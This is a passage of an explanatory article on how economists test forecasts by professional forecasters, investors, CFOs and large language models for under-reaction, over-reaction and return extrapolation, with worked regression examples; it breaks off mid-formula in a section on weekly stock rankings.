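# Testing language-model forecasts for under-reaction, extrapolation and return predictability

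## What do these tests look for, and why apply them to a language model?

An economic forecast puts a number or a probability on something that has not happened yet, such as next quarter's unemployment rate or the stock market's return over the coming year. Economists have collected people's forecasts for decades. They measure how far the forecasts missed and check whether the misses followed a pattern that the forecaster could have spotted beforehand. They developed tests for such patterns using surveys of professional forecasters, investors and company executives. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have also run these tests on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

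The benchmark for these tests is the rational expectations hypothesis, which John Muth proposed in 1961. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, recounts Muth's hypothesis that firms' expectations match, on average, the prediction of economic theory given the same information. If so, economists would hardly need surveys, because anyone with the right model of the economy could compute what people believe. Shleifer (2019), in *The Return of Survey Expectations*, describes how this reasoning led economists to set survey data aside for some decades. They returned to surveys once they had better data and found that they could predict respondents' errors from information the respondents already had. Moll doubts the hypothesis for a different reason. In many modern models, a household that wanted to forecast interest rates rationally would first have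 to forecast the distribution of wealth across the whole economy.

### Errors that someone could have predicted

The tests all use a few common terms. The outcome is the value that eventually occurs. The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. A forecast revision is the change between two successive forecasts of the same outcome. For example, if someone predicts in February that fourth-quarter unemployment will be 4.0%, then raises that forecast to 4.3% in May, the revision is +0.3 percentage points. The information set is everything the forecaster could have used when making the forecast.

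If a forecast uses its information set well, nothing in that set predicts the error. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call this the key property of optimal forecasts, from which the others follow, such as errors that average zero. The reasoning is short. Suppose some known fact did predict the error. The forecaster could then have added the predicted error to the forecast and done better, so the original forecast wasted information. To test for this, an economist picks a known quantity x and fits the line

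error = a + b·x + noise

to a record of past forecasts. For a good forecast both a and b should be zero, give or take chance.

Take a forecaster who predicts inflation in four different quarters and who knows each time whether the oil price has just risen or fallen.

| Oil price beforehand | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | 2.5% | 3.2% | +0.7 |
| Fell | 1.5% | 0.8% | −0.7 |
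| Rose | 2.5% | 2.8% | +0.3 |
| Fell | 1.5% | 1.2% | −0.3 |

The errors average zero, so the forecaster has no overall bias. But the error averages +0.5 after a rise in the oil price and −0.5 after a fall, so the forecaster adjusts in the right direction but not far enough. Anyone who noticed this pattern could add half a point to the forecast after a rise and subtract half a point after a fall, and no error would then exceed 0.2. Four quarters are far too few to rule out luck, so a real test needs a much longer record. The usual test for under-reaction and over-reaction, the error-on-revision regression, has the same form but uses the forecaster's latest revision in place of the oil price.

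A pass applies only to the x that the economist tried. Diebold and Lopez distinguish partial optimality, where some chosen part of the information set fails to predict the error, from full optimality, where no part of it does. In practice economists can test only partial optimality, using longer and longer lists of candidates. Forecasts can also pass without landing close to the outcomes. Diebold and Lopez give the extreme case of a series that is pure noise around zero. The best possible forecast is always zero, so a chart of the forecasts looks nothing like a chart of the outcomes. Stock returns over short periods come fairly close to this, so a large miss on the stock market is weak evidence of a biased forecaster.

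### Three surveys of human forecasters

A test can go wrong if x was not in the information set, so economists value surveys that carefully record who answered what, and when. The best example is the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in the fourth quarter of 1968 and has been run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia since 1990. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the panelists make forecasts as part of their jobs, and the bank publishes each person's forecasts under a confidential ID. Every quarter they project output, unemployment, inflation, interest rates and other series for the current quarter and the next four. These horizons overlap from one survey to the next, so a panelist who projects fourth-quarter unemployment in February projects it again in May, and economists can calculate the revision.

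The survey's timing also shows what panelists could have known. The Philadelphia Fed sends the questionnaire just after the government's first estimate of the previous quarter's GDP, and prints that estimate and other recent data on the form. Its *Survey of Professional Forecasters Documentation* (2021) also counts the monthly employment report as part of the panelists' information, because the report almost always comes out between the mailing and the deadline.

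The American Association of Individual Investors, a US nonprofit, runs a much simpler poll of ordinary investors. Every week it asks its members whether they expect the stock market to rise, stay flat or fall over the next six months. Each member gets one vote, according to the investment researcher Steve LeCompte. Fortune (2025) put the membership at about 150,000 and reported that the association does not disclose how many take part in a given week. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2013) subtracts the percentage of bearish answers from the percentage of bullish ones to get a single series that starts in 1987.

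Forecast errors can't be computed directly from that series, because a reading of +20 means that bulls outnumber bears by 20 percentage points, not that investors expect a 20% return. Greenwood and Shleifer therefore use a Gallup poll that for some years collected investors' return forecasts in percent. They estimate how the Gallup forecasts relate to the association's readings and use that relation to convert the whole series. The converted figures are estimates of the returns members expected, since the members never gave percentage forecasts themselves.

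In a survey that Duke University started in 1996, chief financial officers (CFOs) give a range as well as a central forecast. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2010) reproduces the survey's question about the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. CFOs give the return they expect over the next year, a low figure that they think the actual return has a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure it has a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80% range, so researchers can test the CFOs' confidence as well as their central forecasts. In the surveys from 2001 to 2011, actual returns fell inside the range only 36% of the time. Duke polled 2,000 to 3,000 executives each quarter and usually heard back from 5% to 8%, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that those who reply may differ from those who do not.

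The survey changed in 2020, when the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta joined as partners. *Introducing The CFO Survey* (Graham, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) announced that the survey would cover only US firms at first, streamline its questions and return to the same pool of executives each quarter, whereas Duke had drawn a new sample every time. Respondents include owner-operators, treasurers and accountants as well as CFOs, according to the Richmond Fed's *About the Survey*. In the second quarter of 2026 there were 530 respondents, according to PYMNTS's *Richmond Fed Finds CFOs Trust Own Firm’s Prospects Over US Economy*.

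### How a language model yields a forecast

A language model produces a forecast only when prompted. The researcher writes a prompt, a text containing the question and any background, and the model continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If "rise" has a probability of 60% and "fall" 40% at temperature 1, then "rise" has a probability of about 69% at temperature 0.5, and near temperature zero the software almost always picks "rise".

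Each answer is thus a single draw, and another draw from the same prompt may differ, a difference that can grow when the model searches for news before it answers. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater, found that individual runs of its system were unstable. Some runs missed a key piece of information, others relied on the wrong historical frequency, and randomness occasionally produced an outlier. The researchers average many runs or use another model to reconcile them.

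A model's information set is harder to determine than a panelist's. It consists of the training data, which thin out or stop at a date known as the knowledge cutoff, and whatever the prompt or a search tool supplies. A model asked in 2026 for a forecast "as of" 2015 may therefore have trained on the outcome, a problem called contamination. Telling the model to ignore later events does not solve this. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites evidence that a model told to forget information does not behave like one that never had it. Cutoff dates are also uncertain, which is partly why researchers have shifted toward questions about future events, according to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026).

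Prompts vary from study to study, and some consist of a column of past numbers. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Markus' Academy's summary of a January 2026 talk by the finance professor Clifton Green, describes experiments in which Green and coauthors showed models the recent weekly returns of ten stocks and asked them to rank the stocks by expected performance. They sent each request separately, with no chat history, so that one answer could not influence the next.

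Other researchers give the model news. In a talk for Chicago Booth, the economist Leland Bybee describes feeding GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about 300 *Wall Street Journal* headlines for every month, one at a time. For each headline, Bybee asked the model to predict whether a quantity such as industrial production or the S&P 500 would rise or fall, with "uncertain" as a third option. Bybee combined the answers into a monthly series, much as Greenwood and Shleifer did with the votes of individual investors.

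The remaining common set-up uses open questions about future events. The model receives a yes-or-no question, often gathers its own evidence, and returns a probability. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, so the forecast error is defined as usual. ForecastBench, an ongoing contest run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, draws such questions from prediction markets and from economic and other databases. Epoch AI points out that the training data cannot contain the answers, because nobody knows them when the models respond.

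### Imitating people and forecasting well

Researchers want forecasts from language models for two different jobs, and a test result that shows a model suits one may show that it doesn't suit the other. Bybee wants a stand-in for human respondents. Most surveys of expectations go back only 20 to 40 years, so Bybee used a model to generate 120 years of expectations from old newspapers. For that job the model has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their sound judgments. If investors expect too much after good news, the model should too. An investor choosing where to put money wants forecasts without those mistakes. According to Markus' Academy, Green would like separate models for the two jobs and regards today's systems as an odd mixture.

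A biased model resembles people only if it shows the same biases in the same circumstances. In an earlier study, people were more optimistic about a stock when shown a chart of its past prices than a chart of its past returns. The models in Green's experiments showed the opposite pattern. It is therefore doubtful that such models can stand in for people or give good advice.

Many people already treat these systems as advisers. The same summary cites figures, from the investment website The Motley Fool and from academic work, that 57% of investors use AI for stock research and about a third of those use it for final decisions to buy or sell. Bridgewater built its own forecaster. Such trust seems reasonable at first glance. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, according to the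 Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters' accuracy in that comparison is extrapolated from forecasts collected in 2024.

But an accuracy score is an average, and it can hide an error that would be easy to fix. In the inflation example, the mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) is 0.29, and the half-point correction lowers it to 0.04. The usual breakdown of the score, which Diebold and Lopez use, would not have revealed this. It splits mean squared error into the variance of the errors plus the square of their average. The average error here is zero, so the whole 0.29 counts as variance and looks like random error. Another set of forecasts that missed by about 0.54 each time, up or down with no pattern, would have the same score, but no similar correction would improve it.

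Alur and colleagues at Bridgewater report that language models hedge, tending to pull their probabilities toward 0.5, so an event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. Over many such events, the squared error averages 0.19, which is better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5 but worse than the 0.13 from forecasting 0.85. If the model also hedges on unlikely events, giving 0.4 where 0.15 is right, the errors in the two groups can cancel, leaving an average error of zero. Comparing the errors with the forecasts themselves exposes the problem, because high forecasts turn out too low and low ones too high. The Bridgewater system corrects for this with Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past results that here pushes probabilities away from 0.5.

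## How do economists detect under-reaction and over-reaction to news?

The usual test is a regression of forecast errors in which the known quantity x is the forecaster's own latest revision. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed it in 2015, and economists often call it by their names. They fit the line

error = a + b × revision + residual

to a record of past forecasts. The error here belongs to the newer of the two forecasts, and the residual is whatever part of it the line leaves unexplained.

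Suppose a forecaster raises an inflation forecast from 2.0% to 2.4%. If inflation turns out to be 2.6%, the forecaster raised it too little, and the error and the revision are both positive. If inflation turns out to be 2.1%, the forecaster raised it too much, and the error is negative. A single case proves little, because later events can also affect the outcome. Over a long record, a positive b means that errors tend to have the same sign as revisions, which economists read as under-reaction. With b = 0.5, an upward revision of one point typically leaves the forecast half a point too low, so the revision should have been one and a half times as large. A negative b indicates over-reaction. With b = −0.5, a revision half as large would have been enough. The constant a captures any steady optimism or pessimism.

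The revision is a convenient choice for x because economists can't see everything a forecaster knew. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) uses it to measure how the forecaster responded to whatever news arrived. Forecasters also know their own revisions, so x was certainly in their information set.

### Why a group of rational forecasters can under-react

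Coibion and Gorodnichenko ran the test on consensus forecasts, and they showed that a positive b there does not require anyone to have made a mistake. In their explanation, each forecaster receives a private signal, which equals the true value x plus some noise that differs from person to person. The forecaster then takes a weighted average:

new forecast = (1 − G) × old forecast + G × signal

The weight G lies between 0 and 1. A rational forecaster sets it equal to the variance of x around the old forecast, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. A noisier signal should therefore move the forecast less.

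Now average over a large group. The noise makes some signals too high and others too low, so it cancels and the average signal is x itself:

new consensus = (1 − G) × old consensus + G × x

Subtracting the old consensus from both sides gives the revision, and subtracting the new consensus from x gives the error:

revision = G × (x − old consensus)

error = (1 − G) × (x − old consensus)

Dividing the error by the revision gives b = (1 − G)/G. If the variable keeps changing after the forecast, later shocks add unpredictable noise to the error but don't change b. A weight of G = 0.5 gives b = 1, and G = 0.8 gives b = 0.25. If the signals have no noise, G = 1 and b = 0.

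To see what happens to individual forecasters, suppose G = 0.5 and everyone starts with a forecast of 2%. Inflation will be either 3% or 1%, with equal chances. Each forecaster gets a signal that is either one point too high or one point too low, also with equal chances, so in a large group half get each kind.

| Inflation | Who | Signal | New forecast | Revision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
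| 3% | Half the group | 4% | 3% | +1 | 0 |
| 3% | The other half | 2% | 2% | 0 | +1 |
| 3% | Consensus | | 2.5% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1% | Half the group | 2% | 2% | 0 | −1 |
| 1% | The other half | 0% | 1% | −1 | 0 |
| 1% | Consensus | | 1.5% | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each forecaster in this table made the best possible forecast from the signal they saw. A signal of 4% can occur only if inflation is going to be 3%, while a signal of 2% is equally likely in both cases, so the best forecast after it is 2%. People who revise by a full point make no error, and people who do not revise are too low as often as they are too high. Individual errors are therefore unrelated to individual revisions, and b is zero. When the consensus moves by half a point, inflation turns out to be another half point further in the same direction, so b is 1 for the consensus. Anyone who had seen all the revisions would have known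 what inflation was going to be, but each forecaster saw only one signal.

In practice, forecasters see the consensus forecast after a short delay. Broer and Kohlhas note in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* that the Survey of Professional Forecasters publishes each consensus well before the next round. Bordalo and colleagues let the forecasters in their model see past consensus forecasts and get very similar results, because a past average does not reveal the current quarter's private signals.

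A positive b for a consensus forecast therefore rules out only the combined assumption that all forecasters have the same full information and use it well. To test whether forecasters use their own information well, economists have to run the regression on individual forecasts. Private information can explain a positive b in a consensus only if the forecasters know different things. Repeated answers from one language model to one prompt all rest on the same information, so private information can't explain a positive b in their average.

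Economists can use the formula to infer G from b, but only if the forecasters understand the world they are forecasting. *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations* (Angeletos, Huo and Sastry, 2020) shows that if forecasters misjudge how noisy their signals are, b reflects the weight they think is right. It also shows that if they expect changes in inflation to fade sooner than they actually do, b rises even when the signals are clear.

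### What the surveys show

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated b at 1.2 for the consensus forecast of inflation three quarters ahead, measured by the GDP price index. In their model, this corresponds to G of about 0.45, so forecasters give new information slightly less than half the weight. They also estimated b for each of 13 variables in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, pooling forecasts at several horizons. The average b was close to 0.7, and eight of the 13 estimates were significantly above zero.

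The test became famous for its inflation results, but the inflation estimate depends heavily on the 1970s and early 1980s, when US inflation rose sharply and the Federal Reserve then forced it down. Angeletos and colleagues get 1.53 with data from 1968 to 2017 but only 0.29 with data from 1984 onwards, which is not statistically significant. For unemployment, the estimates from the two samples are similar, at 0.74 and 0.81. The evidence that consensus forecasts under-react is therefore more robust for unemployment than for inflation.

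Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on both the consensus and the individuals. They used 22 series of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a commercial survey of about 40 financial institutions. The consensus b was positive in 17 series, and significantly so at the 5% level in nine. For individuals the picture was nearly the reverse. Their b was negative in 14 series, significantly so in eight at the 5% level and in four more at the 10% level. These are some of the estimates for the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

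| Forecast variable | b, consensus | b, individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GDP price inflation | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

Over-reaction is common among individuals but far from universal. They clearly under-react when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates, and the b of 0.18 for GDP price inflation could be due to chance. Angeletos and colleagues again find that the estimate for inflation depends on the period, with an individual b of 0.14 over the whole sample and −0.26 after 1984.

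Putting all the individuals into one regression also tends to hide over-reaction. A permanent optimist keeps revising downwards after disappointing news, but the outcome still falls short of the new forecast. The revision and the error are both negative, which looks like under-reaction even if the optimist responds too strongly to each piece of news. When Bordalo and colleagues allow each forecaster a separate constant a, the number of series with a negative b rises from 14 to 16, and 12 of the 16 are significant at the 5% level.

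Forecasters can over-react individually while their consensus under-reacts, because each gives too much weight to a private signal and none to the signals others received. Suppose the forecasters in the earlier example move three quarters of the way to their signals when they should move halfway. Someone with a signal of 4% now forecasts 3.5%, a revision of +1.5 followed by an error of −0.5. Across the whole table, the individual b becomes −1/3. But when inflation is 3%, half the group still sees a signal of 2% and doesn't revise, so the consensus is only 2.75%. That is still too low, and the consensus b is +1/3.

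Bordalo and colleagues attribute the over-reaction to representativeness, the tendency to exaggerate the chance of whatever recent news has made more likely. They call the resulting beliefs diagnostic expectations. In their estimates, forecasters respond to news about 50% more strongly than they should, the same size of error as in the example. Broer and Kohlhas propose overconfidence instead. They also find that individual revisions to inflation forecasts are too large, but that the same forecasters over-react to some public information, such as the previous consensus forecast, and under-react to other public information. A general tendency to over-react to news can't explain both. In their model, forecasters believe they are better informed than others, and so misinterpret public figures that reflect what others know.

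### When the same forecasts look both sluggish and excitable

The consensus itself can give conflicting results, depending on the choice of x. *Asymmetric Attention* (Kohlhas and Walther, 2018) studied one-year-ahead forecasts of US output growth between 1970 and 2017. With the forecast revision as x, b was 0.77, the usual sign of under-reaction. With recent output growth as x, b was −0.15, meaning that forecasters expected too much growth after a strong period and too little after a weak one. When both were in the same regression, the slopes were 0.85 and −0.20, respectively. The paper found the same signs for inflation, for professional forecasters in the euro area and for a survey of US households.

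Their explanation assumes forecasters are rational. Output has many components, some of which rise in a boom while others fall. If forecasters follow the rising components more closely, they miss part of what will hold growth back and look as if they are extrapolating from good times. Because their information is still noisy, they also revise their forecasts too little.

The finding about recent outcomes is less secure than the one about revisions. Angeletos and colleagues repeated the test for unemployment and inflation, over the full period and after 1984, and none of their four slopes was distinguishable from zero. The slope for inflation over the full period was even positive. They also note that Kohlhas and Walther, unlike them, measured recent growth relative to a smoothed trend, and that the smoothing uses data from later years, which no forecaster had at the time. This could explain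 part of the apparent predictability.

Kučinskas and Peters (2019), in *Measuring Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that a single slope is the wrong thing to measure. They start with a shock, an unforeseen event such as a jump in oil prices, and compare its actual effect on inflation in each later quarter with the effect built into people's forecasts. People under-react if the effect in their forecasts is too small and over-react if it is too large. The error left by the shock is the actual effect minus the forecast effect, so economists can use the errors to measure the bias in each quarter.

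Economists regress the forecast error one quarter after a shock on the size of the shock, then do the same for the error two quarters after, and so on. The series of slopes is called an impulse response. When a shock raises inflation, positive errors mean under-reaction and negative errors mean over-reaction. The signs reverse when it lowers inflation, so economists need to know the direction of the effect.

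When economists have no separate measure of the shocks, they can use the current forecast error instead. An unbiased forecaster looking one quarter ahead makes errors only because of unforeseeable events, so the current error should not help predict the next one. But errors reflect many kinds of shock at once, so people who over-react to oil prices and under-react to interest rates may appear unbiased.

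Kučinskas and Peters applied both versions to inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Using past errors, they found that the consensus under-reacts to news for up to a year. Four quarters after a surprise of one standard deviation, forecasters still underpredict inflation by about 0.3 standard deviations. Using a separate measure of surprises in US monetary policy, they found under-reaction 8 to 16 quarters afterwards, roughly when policy affects inflation. Individuals over-react to shocks that affect only their own forecasts, for about one quarter. The published article, *Measuring Under- and Overreaction in Expectation Formation* (2024), still concludes that forecasters under-react to shared shocks and over-react to personal ones.

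Angeletos and colleagues followed errors for longer after two large shocks, one that drives most of the business-cycle movement in unemployment and another that drives most of it in inflation. In both cases the consensus forecast responds too little at first and then overshoots. Unemployment peaks about three quarters after the shock and returns to normal by about the twelfth, but forecasters keep expecting it to stay high. The errors change sign after about four quarters for unemployment and about six for inflation. These dates are approximate, because a second estimation method gives about five and eight quarters, and the estimated curves are shown with 68% bands instead of the customary 95%.

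*Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) applies the same approach to output after news about oil supply. The consensus begins to over-react only after twelve quarters, so the delay seems to vary a good deal with the shock and the variable.

Overshooting helps explain how Kohlhas and Walther could get slopes of opposite sign. The table below follows a hypothetical shock that raises unemployment. All figures are in percentage points, unemployment is measured from its normal level, and each forecast is for one quarter ahead.

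| Quarters since shock | Unemployment now | Revision to next quarter's forecast | Next quarter's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 | +0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

In a long record made up of such shocks, upward and downward, the slope on revisions is the sum of the products of error and revision divided by the sum of the squared revisions. This gives 0.19/0.30, or about 0.63, which looks like clear under-reaction. The slope on recent outcomes is negative, because the products of error and current unemployment add up to −0.12. The signs differ because, after an upward shock, most of the revising happens early, when forecasts are too low, while unemployment stays high into the later period, when forecasts are too high. Both slopes are correct, but each averages over the two phases with different weights. The last column shows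 the phases directly.

b can be positive even for a forecaster who never under-reacts in the sense of Kučinskas and Peters. If a shock will raise inflation by 0.5 points in two quarters' time, the forecaster might first predict a rise of 0.9 points, then cut this to 0.6 the next quarter. Both forecasts overstate the effect, but the revision (−0.3) and the revised forecast's error (−0.1) are both negative, which pushes b upwards. If the forecaster gets the more immediate effects of shocks about right, cases like this determine the sign of b.

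There is less agreement on why forecasts overshoot. Angeletos and colleagues attribute the slow start to noisy private information and the overshooting to a belief that shocks last longer than they do. They consider adaptive expectations a poor fit because this old idea, that people correct their last forecast by a fraction of its error, would make individuals sluggish as well. *Adaptive expectations and reaction to information* (2026) finds that a model combining adaptive expectations with noisy signals can match all four patterns: the sluggish consensus, the over-reacting individuals, the extrapolation from recent outcomes and the delayed overshooting. The patterns are therefore compatible with more than one account of how people think.

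### What the test needs as input

The error-on-revision regression needs at least two forecasts of the same event, made at different dates. The Survey of Professional Forecasters provides them because its quarterly horizons overlap. The University of Michigan's survey of households always asks about inflation over the next 12 months, so an answer given in May covers a different 12-month period from one given in February. The change between them reflects both news and the shift in period. Kohlhas and Walther followed Coibion and Gorodnichenko in using only the part of this change that moves with oil prices. With a language model, the researcher has to create the overlap by asking about the same event twice, with the news available at each date.

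For results about individual forecasters, the two forecasts used to calculate a revision also have to come from the same person. Bordalo and colleagues compute revisions for each panelist before averaging, and drop anyone with fewer than ten observations. If an economist only compares one quarter's average forecast with the next, a change in who is on the panel can look like a revision.

The forecast, the revision and the outcome must be in the same units. Panelists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters usually give the level of GDP, which Bordalo and colleagues convert into growth over a year. The conversion matters because if a statistical agency raises its estimate of last year's GDP, panelists will raise their forecasts of the level even if their view of growth has not changed. Panelists also often round interest rates to one decimal place, which can hide a small revision.

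Economists also have to choose a forecast horizon. Bordalo and colleagues look three quarters beyond the survey quarter, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko did for inflation. At that horizon, errors from neighbouring surveys overlap. A recession that begins in the autumn causes errors in the forecasts made in winter, spring and summer, so three large errors may amount to one piece of evidence. Economists widen their margins of error to allow for this. They also need to know which figures had been published by the survey date. Kučinskas and Peters point out that panelists do not yet have the official inflation figure for the current quarter, so a forecast for the next quarter is partly a forecast two quarters ahead. Some correlation between one error and the next is therefore not evidence of bias.

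Outcomes come in several versions, or vintages. An agency's first estimate of GDP may differ from the one it publishes years later, after it has collected more data and perhaps changed its definitions. Bordalo and colleagues use first releases, to match the information forecasters had as closely as possible. For growth over a year, they divide the first estimate of the final quarter by the estimate of the starting quarter published at the same time, so that both come from one vintage. Angeletos and colleagues think final figures make more sense if forecasters are trying to predict what really happens. Both groups also ran the regression with the other vintage and got similar results.

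Random noise in a reported forecast, including a recording mistake, pushes the individual b downwards, because a number that is accidentally too high raises the revision and lowers the error. Among 7,438 individual inflation forecasts, Angeletos and colleagues found 57 with extreme errors, many apparently typing mistakes such as an extra digit. They trimmed these and used the median forecast as the consensus.

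### How a sensible forecaster can fail

Some forecasters have good reasons not to report their best estimate. A treasury that suffers more from a shortfall in tax revenue than from a surplus may deliberately forecast too low. If it always subtracts the same margin, its errors are positive on average, which affects a but not b. If it subtracts more when the economy becomes uncertain, the wider margin lowers the forecast and raises the later error, so the treasury appears to over-react. Bordalo and colleagues doubt that such asymmetric losses explain their results, because average errors are close to zero for most variables.

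Concern for reputation can make forecasters appear to under-react or over-react. A forecaster who wants to stay near the consensus will play down private information, while one who hopes to win a contest by standing out will exaggerate it. Bordalo and colleagues find significant over-reaction both in Blue Chip, which publishes forecasters' names, and in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which keeps them anonymous, so a wish for public attention can't be the whole explanation.

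A forecaster may also still be learning how the economy works. The regression uses the whole record, including years after the early forecasts were made. Someone who had known only brief bursts of inflation could reasonably have expected the rise of the 1970s to be brief too, raised their forecasts a little each time, and repeatedly forecast too low. Those errors would produce a positive b even if the forecaster drew the right conclusions from each new figure. Kučinskas and Peters accept that their measure has the same limitation, and that a perfectly Bayesian forecaster, who updates exactly as probability theory requires, can look biased if they don't know the true process behind the data.

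Economists can check whether a pattern was usable at the time, and not just visible in hindsight, by correcting forecasts using only the data then available. They estimate a and b on the record up to, say, 1990, add the predicted error to the next forecast, check whether the forecast improves, and repeat the process for the next quarter. A pattern that does not last will fail this check. If the consensus forecast for inflation rises by 0.4 points, the slope of 1.53 that Angeletos and colleagues found for the whole period implies adding about 0.6 points, while their slope for the years after 1984 implies adding only about 0.1.

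Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, argue that economists should reject rational expectations only if they can predict errors in this way. They find that the regressions in the literature often do badly, seem unstable, and could not have helped anyone improve the forecasts at the time. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, an article about joint work with Roman Frydman, likewise reports that the relation between errors and revisions in inflation forecasts changed between 1970 and 2021.

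Some biases remain after the check, most notably the average error in interest-rate forecasts. In the data of Bordalo and colleagues, the consensus forecast was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points too high for most interest rates, probably because rates declined for decades and forecasters only partly adjusted to the trend. Eva and Winkler's result means that someone with no knowledge of the future could have noticed this bias and improved the forecasts, even if it began as honest learning.

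## How do economists detect return extrapolation?

The error-on-revision regression is hard to use on stock-market forecasts because it needs two forecasts of the same return. Surveys rarely provide these, since most ask about the next six or twelve months, a period that shifts with each survey. Economists instead check whether people expect high returns after past returns have been high, and whether the high returns then occur.

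Greenwood and Shleifer used a three-step test that later studies followed. Their data came from six US surveys covering different parts of the period from 1963 to 2011: the Gallup poll, the Duke survey of CFOs, the American Association of Individual Investors poll, a weekly tally of opinions in more than 120 investment newsletters, Robert Shiller's survey of wealthy investors, and 22 rounds of the University of Michigan's household survey.

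### The three steps

In the first step, they regress expectations on past returns and on how expensive the market is:

expected return = a + b × return over the past 12 months + c × log(price/dividends) + residual

A positive b means that people become more optimistic after the market has risen. For Gallup's investors, a 20% rise over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher. Past returns alone account for 61% of the variation in the Gallup series, but only 13% for the CFOs and almost none in Shiller's survey. Earnings growth, unemployment and other economic conditions explain little more of the variation. People also give the most weight to recent returns. On average across the surveys, a return from four quarters earlier gets about a tenth of the weight of the latest quarter's return.

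The second step compares people's expectations with a statistical measure of expected return, usually the dividend–price ratio. When this ratio is high, shares are cheap relative to their dividends, so either dividends will grow slowly or later returns will be high. In US data, high ratios have mostly been followed by high returns rather than slow dividend growth, so economists take a high ratio as a sign of high future returns. If survey respondents had rational expectations and both measures were free of noise, their expectations would be perfectly correlated with the ratio.

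The third step checks the expectations against what happened:

realised return = a + b × expected return + residual

Greenwood and Shleifer regress the realised return, minus the interest on Treasury bills, on the forecast. For a good forecast, the slope b should be 1. Subtracting the forecast from both sides gives a regression of forecast errors on forecasts with a slope of b − 1, so if b is 1, the forecast does not predict its own error.

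| Survey | Correlation with dividend–price ratio | b, next year's return | b, next three years' return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | −0.33 | −2.0 | −7.5 |
| CFOs | −0.44 | −2.1 | −5.0 |
| Individual investors' association | −0.31 | −1.7 | −4.2 |
| Newsletters | −0.19 | −1.5 | −5.3 |
| Shiller | −0.55 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Michigan | −0.57 | −8.1 | too few surveys |

Every number in the table is negative, but many of the slopes could be due to chance. At one year, only the newsletter and Michigan slopes are significantly below zero at the 5% level. At three years, only the Gallup and newsletter slopes are.

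Comparing the slopes with 1 is more relevant, and Greenwood and Shleifer report rejecting a slope of 1 for five of seven series (the six surveys and an index that combines three of them). One of these rejections appears to come from a mix-up of units. They entered the CFOs' forecasts in percent but the returns as fractions, so a perfect forecast would have a slope of 0.01. Their estimate of −0.021 is only about one standard error from 0.01. The table above puts all the slopes in the same units.

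### Reading the slopes

A forecaster with a b of 0.3 exaggerates but gets the direction right, so a user can correct the forecasts by shrinking them. With a negative b, the direction is wrong too. Suppose investors expect a return of 8% in one year and 12% in another. With a b of −2, the return after the 12% forecast will on average be 8 points lower than after the 8% forecast, although the investors expected it to be 4 points higher.

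A user would do better to ignore such a forecast. Following the forecasts unadjusted, instead of always predicting the forecaster's own average, changes the mean squared error by (1 − 2b) × the variance of the forecasts, so it reduces the error only if b is above one half. In principle a user could do the opposite of what the forecaster suggests, but Gallup expectations explain only about 6% of the variation in the next year's returns, so the gain would be small and unreliable.

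A positive slope in the first step is evidence of a mistake only if it exceeds the slope in actual returns, which economists get by regressing each period's return on the one before. If the market did return 1.8 points more after a 20% rise, investors who expected this would be right. The slope in actual returns depends on the horizon. Individual stocks that have done well for several months tend to keep doing well for a while, but last week's winners often fall back the next week. The third step helps to distinguish extrapolation from rational expectations because, as Sui (2018) explains, rational expectations imply a positive link between expectations and later returns, while extrapolation implies a negative one.

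### Weekly rankings of individual stocks

Da, Huang and Jin (2020), in *Extrapolative beliefs in the cross-section*, ran a similar test on individual stocks using data from the website Forcerank. Each week its users ranked ten stocks, usually from one industry, by how much they expected each to gain over the following week. They earned points for accuracy and could not see one another's rankings. The study covered 1,396 of these contests from 2016 and 2017, with 1,045 users. The researchers scored each user's ranking from 10 for the top stock to 1 for the bottom, then averaged each stock's scores across users.

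To explain the average score, they used the stock's returns over the past 12 weeks, each measured relative to the other stocks in the contest:

score = λ₀ + λ₁ × (w₀R₀ + w₁R₁ + … + w₁₁R₁₁) + residual

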